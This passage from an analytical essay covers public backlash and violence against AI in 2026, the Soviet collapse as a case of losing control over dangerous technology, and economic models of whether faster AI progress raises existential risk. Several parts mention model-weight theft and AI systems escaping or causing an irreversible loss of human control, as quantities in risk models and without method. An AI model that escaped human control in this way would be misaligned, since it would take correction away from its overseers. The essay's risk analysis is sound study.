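Most of this opposition goes through ordinary politics. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centres. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed local politicians who had approved one, according to The Week's *AI*, a round-up of press coverage.

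Residents who oppose data centres mainly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space. They could have the same complaints about a large factory unrelated to AI. The opposition still shows that fast AI development can cause conflict even while firms are slow to adopt AI, because developers build data centres before most of the economy uses the AI that runs in them.

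### The attacks of 2026

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Neither Gibson nor his eight-year-old son, who was in the house, was hurt. Police had made no arrest when The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) appeared later that month.

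On 10 April, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested him the same day as he allegedly tried to break into the company's headquarters. He was carrying a list of AI leaders to kill and a manifesto that described AI as a threat to humanity. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. On 12 April, police arrested a man and a woman for allegedly firing a gun outside Altman's home.

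Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, adds a case from June, when the FBI announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with drones carrying explosives. An affidavit alleges that one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group whose many concerns included data centres using up local water, so AI is at most a minor part of the case.

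Abrams argues that violence against technology is accelerating and that hostility to AI has become a worldview of its own, no longer part of far-left or far-right politics. The manifesto fits the claim about a separate worldview. A few incidents in one spring are not enough to show that violence is accelerating, because journalists who have just covered one attack are quicker to notice the next and connect it with AI.

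The public response to the attacks may be more worrying than the number of attacks. Many people on social media justified the attacks on Altman, and some activists called the suspect a hero. Online comments come from people who choose to write them, so they are weak evidence of how common such views are. They could still encourage someone already considering violence.

### Four different grievances

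Anger about AI has at least four sources, and they call for different remedies.

Jobs are the most widespread worry. The New Republic, citing Stanford University's yearly survey of the AI field, reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Only 23% of the public thought AI's long-term effect on work would be good, compared with 73% of experts. Yet none of the attackers or suspects is known to have acted over a lost job, the motive one would expect from a comparison with the Swing riots.

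Local costs are the main complaint against data centres, and perhaps the easiest to address. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to subsidise electricity rates and limit water use where it builds them. The New Republic notes that no independent party checks whether Microsoft keeps this promise.

Resentment of concentrated wealth and power is harder to satisfy because it is about who makes the decisions, so someone who feels it might object to AI even if it created plenty of jobs. The journalist Jasmine Sun uses the term "AI populism" for the belief that AI is a project of out-of-touch billionaires who are forcing it on everyone else. Abrams writes that technology executives have gained influence in Washington and that some of the largest companies spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trust AI companies to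 decide how AI is developed and used.

Fear of extinction appears in the manifesto that police found after the fire attack on Altman's home. It differs from the other three fears because no compensation would satisfy someone who thinks that AI will kill everybody, whereas a person who expects to lose a job can hope for retraining or a pension. AI executives have also voiced this fear, and some people in the industry have called for a slowdown. Experts who spoke to Combs (2026) for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* thought that talk of AI as inevitable could make people desperate. Even so, very few of the many people who have heard warnings of extinction have attacked anyone.

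The speed of AI development could aggravate all four. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, argues that responsibility for AI's harms is often unclear and that the technology moves faster than regulators or courts can respond. People who see no prospect of redress may then turn to violence. This explanation of how speed leads to instability is plausible, but so far it is a framework for sorting cases, and nobody has tested it by comparing places or periods with faster and slower change.

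### Turchin and the surplus of graduates

Peter Turchin, a scientist who moved from studying animal populations to history, thinks frustrated graduates are more dangerous to a state than poor workers. His structural-demographic theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, centres on "elite overproduction", in which a society produces more people who expect power and status than it has positions for. In *End Times* (2023), Turchin compares this to musical chairs with a growing number of players. The losers have education and contacts that poor workers by themselves often lack, and can use them to organise other people's discontent.

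Turchin combines three pressures into an index of political stress:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) rises when wages grow more slowly than the economy and when more of the population is young and urban. Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) rises with the number of people competing for each elite position. State fiscal distress (SFD) rises with public debt and distrust of government. The index is the product of all three, so widespread poverty adds little to it if the elite is small and content.

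In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He pointed to stagnant wages, inequality, debt and a surplus of young people with advanced degrees. He also noted that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested another peak around 2020. Ten years later, he and Andrey Korotayev found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had increased in the United States and several large European countries. Turchin and Goldstone expected the 2020s to be turbulent too.

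Sceptics, many of them historians, doubt that history follows laws of this kind. Three peaks are very few to infer a cycle from. "Elite" is a loose category, and a researcher who knows when past crises occurred can choose measures that happen to rise before them. A correct forecast supports the theory, but the unrest of 2020 also had immediate causes, including a pandemic and the police killing of George Floyd, that nobody could have predicted from data on wages and degrees.

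If Turchin is right, AI could be unusually destabilising. It might remove the junior posts through which graduates enter the professions while enriching a small number of owners, leaving more people competing for fewer elite positions. The labour market doesn't yet show this clearly. Fairlie and Wu found no rise in graduate unemployment relative to other groups. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the decline in AI-exposed occupations fell on young workers without degrees, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose. Graduate unemployment in those occupations also rose by 0.55 points, which suggests that more graduates were moving in and out of jobs. But Turchin's theory concerns people who aim for elite positions, and many of them may be employed and still bitterly disappointed.

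The theory also makes AI's effect harder to detect, because Turchin forecast political instability for the 2020s before ChatGPT was released. If American politics became more violent during the decade, that alone would not show that AI was responsible.

### Instability, or violence at the edges?

A gun attack on an elected official's home is a serious form of instability, but the violence over AI has been small in scale. The Swing riots produced thousands of incidents in a country with far fewer people than the United States has today, while there were no more than five attacks over AI in the spring of 2026. There is no public evidence that one organisation was behind these scattered attacks. The political system also still works. In the same months, hundreds of groups petitioned, lobbied and voted, and often got what they wanted.

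A few attacks could still do disproportionate damage if they frightened officials into changing their votes or leaving office. Americans' trust in their government is also low. Abrams reports that in 2025 only 17% trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, and that 31% trust it to regulate AI responsibly, one of the lowest figures in the world.

Governments can also make matters worse. According to Abrams, American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential threat to national security. Police have good reason to look for people planning attacks, but if they treat everyone who speaks at a planning meeting as a suspect, some residents will stop coming and be less able to use the lawful process that has kept most of this conflict peaceful.

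## State collapse and dangerous technology: the Soviet Union in 1991

Violence over AI has not come close to bringing down a government. The Soviet Union is the clearest case of what a state's collapse can do to dangerous technology. When it fell apart in the last months of 1991, it had 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons and the world's largest biological weapons programme. As far as anyone knows, no warhead went missing, but thieves took bomb material from laboratories and naval yards, and some of it has never been found.

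### What was at stake

Strategic nuclear weapons are long-range weapons meant for an enemy's homeland. A CIA list from September 1991, included in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), shows 3,429 of them outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. This was a little under 30% of the Soviet total. Tactical weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, were in 14 of the 15 Soviet republics, although American leaders did not know this at the time, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

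In December 1991 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said on television that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, they could still lose control of as many as 250. The 99% figure was hypothetical. The CIA had judged Soviet controls generally adequate unless there was a major crisis, such as a nationwide civil war.

The explosive material was harder to keep track of. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Russia later turned 500 tonnes of HEU from its warheads into reactor fuel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, reports that a simple bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima needs about 50 kilograms, which is one ten-thousandth of those 500 tonnes.

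Soviet nuclear sites had relied for security on the secret police and on keeping staff isolated. The US embassy reported in 1994 that they lacked the site-by-site protection normal in America. Some had no seals, no badge system and no computerised record of what they held. The uranium became less secure as the police state weakened. In July 1993 the two main weapons design centres could not pay their staff.

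The Soviet biological weapons programme had about 50 institutes and 60,000 employees by the late 1980s, according to *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The figure of 60,000 comes from a former deputy head of the programme who had moved to the United States. The National Academies give a lower estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 specialists. Most of these people could not have made a weapon by themselves, but an official who worked with the institutes told GAO that as many as 5,000 senior scientists posed a serious risk.

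For existential risk, the scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme may have mattered more than a stolen nuclear bomb. A bomb in a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but humanity would recover. The programme had worked on smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person.

### Nuclear command during the August coup

On 18 August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government, army and secret police (the KGB) detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Crimea. He had with him the officers who looked after the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal through which he could authorise a nuclear strike. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) traces what happened to the briefcase, using testimony that Russian prosecutors collected from the officers.

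At 16:32 all their normal lines went dead. A general who had joined the plot told them that communications would stay down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. In Moscow, the colonel responsible for the briefcase got no explanation until 7:45 the next morning, when a duty officer blamed a rockslide. By then the colonel had heard about the takeover on the radio. That afternoon the officers left the residence on Moscow's orders, and in the evening they flew back with the briefcase, whose memory was now blank.

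The plotters did not gain the control that Gorbachev had lost. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, both supported the coup and also had nuclear briefcases. Operators in Moscow deactivated these after the president's disappeared. There is no evidence that the vice-president, whom the plotters had put in Gorbachev's place, received one. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed. Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who say the three agreed to block any orders from the plotters.

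This did not make the arsenal safe. The General Staff could still launch a retaliatory strike without the president, according to the official who oversaw the Soviet arms industry. If a radar had given a false alarm during those three days, the decision might have fallen to officers whose chief backed an illegal government. The Moscow Times reported that Moiseev claimed he had been in complete control of the arsenal and had shut the politicians out. Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers worked and the weakness was political, because officers who should have protected the president's authority gave way to the KGB out of long habit.

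On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons during the coup. Gorbachev replied, "Absolutely." Nunn did not believe him, and the officers' testimony suggests that Nunn was right. Gorbachev had doubts too, and later that month the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Asks New Safeguards on A-Arms Use* (1991) reported that he had ordered a commission to find out whether the plotters could have launched an attack.

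### How the warheads returned to Russia

American leaders disagreed about whether to welcome a break-up. Cheney wanted one because it would weaken an enemy. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought that dividing the strategic missiles among several republics could reduce the size of any attack on the United States. Others feared what one official called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons".

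President George H. W. Bush expected Gorbachev to lose power soon and did not wait for a treaty. On 27 September he presented a package of deep nuclear cuts, many of them unilateral, and on 5 October the Soviets responded with cuts of their own. The military had moved the tactical warheads to Russia by May 1992, according to *Soviet Union and weapons of mass destruction*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

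In November 1991 Congress passed an amendment by Nunn and his fellow senator Richard Lugar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, it let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget helping the Soviet Union and its successors transport, store, disable and destroy their weapons. Bush signed it on 12 December, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

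The strategic warheads took longer to remove because they gave the new states something to bargain with. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed in the Lisbon Protocol of 1992 to give them up, but Ukraine held out for compensation and promises of security, though its position was not strong. A Russian technical assessment from 1994 argued that Ukraine could not have kept the warheads safely, since they had a permitted life of 12 years and some were close to that limit. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left Kazakhstan by April 1995, Ukraine by June 1996 and Belarus by November 1996, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*.

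Russia broke its promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea. By then the memorandum had helped to remove the warheads, but another country in Ukraine's position might now refuse such a deal.

The National Security Archive gives Nunn-Lugar much of the credit for the fact that no warhead leaked. That seems fair for the strategic weapons, but less so for the tactical ones, which soldiers had brought back to Russia within five months of the law's passage. Russia never let the Americans into many of its nuclear weapons facilities, and most of the programme's joint work ended after the agreement behind it expired in 2013.

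### Jobs for weapons scientists

To keep weapons scientists from selling their skills, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow in 1992. It paid grants for civilian research directly into scientists' own accounts. By 2001 Congress had set aside $227 million for this centre and a similar one in Ukraine, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts more than 22,000 weapons scientists who got civilian work through American programmes. However, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) noted that the grants did not necessarily support scientists full-time.

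The biologists got less attention. From 1994 to 1999 the United States spent about $20 million on research with them, reaching some 745 senior scientists, or around 15% of the 5,000 who worried officials most. American officials told GAO that the grants had kept Iran away from experts at more than 15 institutes, but they were judging their own programme. Iran and Syria appear to have hired a few Russian specialists in the 1990s. GAO also warned that the grants could help scientists maintain weapons skills, because vaccine research and weapons research use much of the same knowledge.

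### Stolen uranium

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (2001) lists 13 confirmed cases in which highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium left Soviet-era facilities illegally. The table shows the largest. Most weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%.

| Source of the uranium | Amount and enrichment | What became of it |
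|---|---|---|
| Luch institute, Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg at 90% | Police seized it in October 1992 |
| Andreeva Guba naval base, 1993 | 1.8 kg at 36% | Security forces caught the thieves in Russia |
| Sevmorput shipyard, 1993 | 4.5 kg at 20% | A co-worker told the authorities |
| Probably Elektrostal, date unknown | 3.05 kg at 90% | Agents arrested three sellers in 1994 |
| Elektrostal, 1994 | 1.7 kg at 21% | Agents posed as buyers in 1995 |
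| Probably Obninsk, date unknown | 2.7 kg at 87.7% | Czech police found it in a parked car |
| Sukhumi institute, Georgia, date unknown | 2 kg at 90% | Nobody has recovered it |

Many of the thieves were badly paid insiders. The engineer at Luch stole small amounts of uranium over five months without a buyer in mind, and police found it only because they suspected him of stealing equipment, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. A metalworker at Elektrostal hid the uranium he stole in a bag of apples. In 1998 Russian agents said they had stopped workers in the Chelyabinsk region from stealing 18.5 kilograms, about as much as the total from all 13 confirmed cases.

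Sukhumi was the only one of the 13 where the material was never found. Fighting between Georgia and the breakaway region of Abkhazia closed the institute there in 1992. When Russian inspectors arrived in 1997, they found the buildings abandoned and the uranium gone. One site is weak evidence, but it fits the CIA's view that civil war would pose the greatest danger.

The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2002) reported an estimate by Stanford researchers that the authorities recover only 30 to 40% of stolen material. Police had seized 40 kilograms of Russian material by then, so the estimate implies that another 60 to 93 kilograms were missing. That figure seems hard to check, because nobody can count thefts that went unnoticed.

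Some physical evidence suggests a larger theft. Police in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011 seized small samples of highly enriched uranium in matching containers, and forensic scientists concluded that the samples came from the same stockpile, probably at Russia's Mayak plant. Each time, the sellers said they had more. Five current or former American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that intelligence agencies now believe thieves stole enough for a bomb.

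But the Bulgarian sample resembled the samples that Russian plants keep from each production run. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, could imagine a thief sweeping a roomful of them into a suitcase. Several hundred ten-gram samples, each the size of the Bulgarian one, would weigh only a few kilograms.

### What one survived collapse can show

No catastrophe followed the Soviet collapse, but this is weak evidence about the odds. If a collapse of this kind has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of a good outcome is 99%, compared with 90% if the risk is 10%. A single good outcome therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. It is stronger evidence against very high estimates, since a good outcome is twice as likely if the risk is close to zero as if it is 50%.

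Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to study a collapse that killed everyone. Historians will therefore always find that humanity has survived so far, whatever the risk was. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about p, since anyone able to look is certain to see it. Others reply that a high p would have made it unlikely that anyone would be alive to look, so survival is some evidence against a high p.

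This dispute matters less for 1991 than one might expect, because a terrorist bomb or a nuclear war between two former republics would have left many people alive to study it. The fact that neither happened is therefore ordinary evidence, and it suggests that the controls held better than many people feared.

Near misses provide more cases to study than catastrophes do, but someone has to judge how close each one came to catastrophe. The August coup cut the Soviet president off from his nuclear forces. Tsypkin gives no sign that the plotters wanted to launch nuclear weapons, so the coup came much closer to a loss of civilian control than to nuclear war.

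It isn't clear that the collapse raised the risk of existential catastrophe, because the alternative was a Soviet Union that survived with its arsenal intact. The break-up put uranium on the black market, but it also pushed Bush to offer nuclear cuts while there was still a Soviet leadership to accept them. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* responded with the largest move away from midnight in the history of its Doomsday Clock, which expresses its view of how close the world is to disaster. Instability may have made nuclear terrorism more likely but all-out nuclear war less likely, and only all-out war is a plausible route to extinction.

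### Warheads, data centres and model weights

The Soviet successor states were best at keeping control of what they could count. They apparently lost no warheads, but they lost some uranium, and nobody knows how much expertise people took with them when they left. Warheads were also better guarded, so counting doesn't fully explain the difference, but it made theft easier to detect and made it possible to verify withdrawals.

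A new government or a foreign inspector could find and guard AI data centres, as with the Soviet warheads, because the centres are large, stay in one place and use enormous amounts of electricity. They could also cut off the power. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much more like expertise. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and returning one copy does not prove that there are no others. Weights also don't decay as warheads do. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it. The risk of theft applies to the more capable models that companies keep private, because anyone can already download the weights of open-weight models.

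With AI, a state in trouble would also find it harder to accept help from a rival. Russia took American money because it was poor and the Cold War was over, and even then it kept foreigners out of its military biology institutes. Americans inspecting a missile silo could not take the missile, but an inspector with access to a model's weights might be able to copy them. The state could therefore reasonably see an offer of help as an attempt at theft.

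Four months passed between the coup and Gorbachev's resignation, and it took nearly five more years to get the last warheads out of Belarus. The warheads did not become more powerful during the negotiations, but if AI kept improving at its recent pace, a country that took five years to secure its best models would have to protect many new and more capable ones during that time.

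## Does faster technology raise or lower existential risk?

Whether faster technology raises or lowers existential risk depends on where the risk comes from and on whether safety measures keep up. Slower progress looks safer if it takes years to secure a new AI model. Some economists argue that slower progress could be more dangerous, because the world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses, and would live with those dangers for longer before better defences arrive.

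The best-known version of the economists' argument is the paper *Existential Risk and Growth*. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019) wrote the first draft as a student at Columbia University. Its main finding was that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and Aschenbrenner (2020) kept that finding. The economist Philip Trammell joined him for a version with a new model in December 2024, and they revised it a year later. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment firm that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in fast progress.

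### From yearly hazard to total risk

The hazard rate, δ, is the probability of an existential catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative hazard, X, and the total risk follows from X:

P = 1 − exp(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt

A hazard of 0.1% a year for a century gives X = 0.1 and a total risk of 9.5%. Over 10,000 years the same hazard gives X = 10, and catastrophe is almost certain. Humanity can therefore expect a long future only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to stay finite. Many people who worry about existential risk hope this will happen, and that the present is a temporary "time of perils".

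### Less time at each dangerous level

State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a dangerous level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world that has only this kind of risk, so that δ depends on nothing but the level of technology, A. They then add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

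Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. If humanity passes through a dangerous level twice as fast, it spends half as long there, so that level adds half as much to X, the total hazard. People living through the acceleration may see the yearly hazard rise because more dangerous technology arrives sooner, but the total still falls. If X was already infinite, catastrophe was certain and faster technology cannot make it more likely.

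Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this world, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

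The argument works only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, vaccines as well as engineered viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is δ = A·x, where A = (1 + t)^k is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² represents safety measures that improve with calendar time, however fast technology advances. If k is 0.5, the hazards add up to 2 and humanity has a 13.5% chance of survival. If k is 1.5, the hazards add up without limit and catastrophe is certain. Laws, treaties and the training of inspectors probably depend partly on calendar time, so this is a serious problem for applying the argument to AI.

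### The existential-risk Kuznets curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard can eventually fall because societies buy more safety as they grow richer. The environmental Kuznets curve is a similar theory about pollution, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

In the model, society chooses x, the share of its potential consumption that it keeps instead of giving up for safety:

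C = A·x and δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

C is actual consumption, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. Giving up consumption might mean banning a risky process or paying for a system to detect pandemics. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and lowering x reduces it. A hypothetical planner chooses x to maximize people's expected well-being, giving less weight to the future than to the present.

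The planner's choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of another dollar to 35% of what it was, so staying alive becomes more valuable relative to consuming more. Society therefore uses new technology freely while it is poor, and the hazard rises. Beyond a certain level of wealth, it gives up some consumption for safety, and if γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely. Faster growth gets society to that level sooner. The prospect of a richer future can also justify more caution now.

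Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with growth of 2% a year and a current hazard of 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. In the simulation, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Their formulas also imply that in the distant future the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, while consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%. They chose some of the values to make a clear graph, so the 65% is not a forecast.

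This argument holds only if safety spending can reduce the hazard enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society could always reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. If that is false, only an endless fall in consumption could prevent catastrophe. In his first draft, Aschenbrenner similarly found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy adds much more danger than safety spending can remove and research also quickly becomes harder.

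*Summary*, an online digest of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes another objection to the early drafts, which treated consumption as the source of danger. The worst risks plausibly come from technology, so a society that consumed less would not necessarily be safer. The 2024 paper makes the hazard depend directly on technology and presents this as an answer to Thorstad. But its model still measures technology by how much people could consume, so danger and wealth rise together. With AI, they could rise at different times if a dangerous AI system arrived years before most people became richer.

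A reader quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that speeding up technology makes sense if the peak of danger is still ahead and very high, as it might be with AGI. If humanity has to cross that peak anyway, crossing it faster still reduces state risk. But the reader's alternative was to spend a larger share on safety without changing growth, which would lower the peak. People who care mainly about those alive today also have a reason to delay the peak. In slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology.

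### When the step itself is dangerous

Transition risk comes from developing something new. A laboratory might create a virus that escapes, or a company might train an AI that it cannot control. If nobody ran such experiments, this risk would be zero, so permanently halting development would be safest if there were no other kind of risk.

Slowing down is different from halting, because humanity still runs every experiment, only later. To see whether that helps, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with speed raised to a power, ζ. Leaving safety policy aside, the cumulative hazard becomes

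X = ∫ δ̄·A^α·Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

If ζ = 1, running two experiments this year is exactly as dangerous as running one this year and one next year, so speed does not affect total risk. Doing both this year is more dangerous if ζ is above 1, perhaps because the same few experts have to check both experiments at once, and less dangerous if ζ is below 1.

A planner who responds well to danger can offset some of the harm from haste. Once society has started to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1). That threshold is 5 with the values in the simulation, so haste would have to be very harmful to raise total risk in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result because it assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once. That is true of testing wastewater for new viruses, but every laboratory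 needs its own protective equipment.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This claim is more careful than the 2024 version's, which was that acceleration typically increases risk only with extreme policy failures or where acceleration itself adds enough risk. The business writer Web Smith, in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took the 2025 conclusion as a reason for leaders to speed up whenever they face danger. That doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be above zero and still lower than today's.

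### A worked example

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of risk combine. Suppose that humanity has to get through a dangerous stretch of technology that lasts 100/g years, where g is the pace of progress and today's pace is 1. The state hazard is 0.2% a year. The transition hazard is 0.1% a year times g², so doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous in this respect. Multiplying each hazard by the length of the stretch gives

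X = 0.2/g + 0.1g

| Pace, g | Years in the stretch | State part of X | Transition part of X | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 36.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 25.9% |
| 1.41 | 71 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 24.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 36.2% |

Total risk is lowest where its two parts are equal, at a speed of g = √(0.2/0.1) ≈ 1.41. Changes in speed matter little near that point, and doubling g from 1 to 2 leaves total risk unchanged. Risk is much higher at very low or very high speeds.

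The best pace depends on the ratio of the two hazards, which nobody has measured. If the transition hazard were four times as large, the best pace would be 0.71, and slowing down from today's pace would reduce risk. If the transition hazard were proportional to g instead of g², it would contribute 0.1 to X at any speed, and going faster would always be safer. People who agree about the dangers in the example could therefore disagree about whether to slow down, because they disagree about how the transition hazard changes with speed.

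### How far to go: Jones

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his main example, AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop at any time, keep what it has gained and face no further risk. It should stop when another year of danger costs as much as another year of growth is worth:

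δ·v = g

Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. v starts at 6, and society should stop when it reaches 0.10/0.01 = 10. Even a modest change in γ, which describes how people value extra consumption, greatly changes how much risk they should accept. If γ is 1, society should stop after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and have accepted a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, v rises much faster, and society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%.

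As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, Jones's model is a case in which ζ = 1. Reaching a given level of wealth carries the same risk at any speed, so the model gives no reason to avoid speed in itself. Stopping is also perfectly safe in the model, but in a world with nuclear weapons, a halt would leave other dangers in place.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimated that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified even if people placed no value on future generations. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner assumed that AI could eventually do all human work and compared welfare across scenarios ranging from abundance to extinction. They similarly found that even a small probability of extinction justifies large investments in AI safety, and that current efforts fall short. A society could follow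 their advice on safety spending whether it developed AI quickly or slowly.

Jones (2026) has since argued in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that the economic gains may come slowly. He compares the economy to a chain whose weak links are the tasks AI cannot yet do. Growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removed nearly all of these weak links, but that may take decades. If he is right, the wealth meant to pay for safety could arrive well after the first dangerous models. Jones disclosed that Anthropic approached him after the article was in proof, and that he has been its paid employee since 30 June 2026.

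### Waiting to learn: Acemoglu and Lensman

A society can also develop a technology quickly and adopt it slowly. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes every industry that adopts it more productive, but its misuse may cause a disaster. Nobody knows in advance whether it will, and industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back.

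Time without a disaster is evidence of safety. Suppose that people start with a 50% belief that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without one, the belief should fall to 27%:

0.5e^(−1) / (0.5 + 0.5e^(−1)) ≈ 0.27

These illustrative numbers show why Acemoglu and Lensman recommend adopting the technology gradually, usually speeding up as confidence grows. They also find that faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because more is at stake while people are still learning. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

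The case for waiting is weaker if people can learn about a danger only by using the technology. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that faster adoption may then be better, especially if adoption is easy to reverse. This argument is more convincing for a faulty office assistant than for an AI that might escape human control, because an escape could leave people no chance to apply what they learned.

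This contradicts Trammell and Aschenbrenner less directly than it may seem to. They say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating how people use risky technology. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it leads to strict regulation of that use sooner.

### Eighteen months of AI development

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model runs over centuries. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to just 18 months. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take about that long, at full speed, to go from automating software engineering to beating the best human experts at almost all cognitive work. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control, and its monthly hazard is

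λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. The first term in the bracket is state hazard and the second is transition hazard, which Gan calls step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard of the current model and all later ones.

If S never grew, slowing down would only do harm, because it would add months of state hazard without making the steps any safer. Slowing down helps because researchers can use the extra time. Gan calculates that a month's pause reduces total risk when

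m·R > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, R is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, a month of pause removes 0.086 × 1.386 ≈ 0.119 of future hazard and adds only 0.002. From about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and few later steps remain to protect.

This favours an early pause. But if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves to about month nine.

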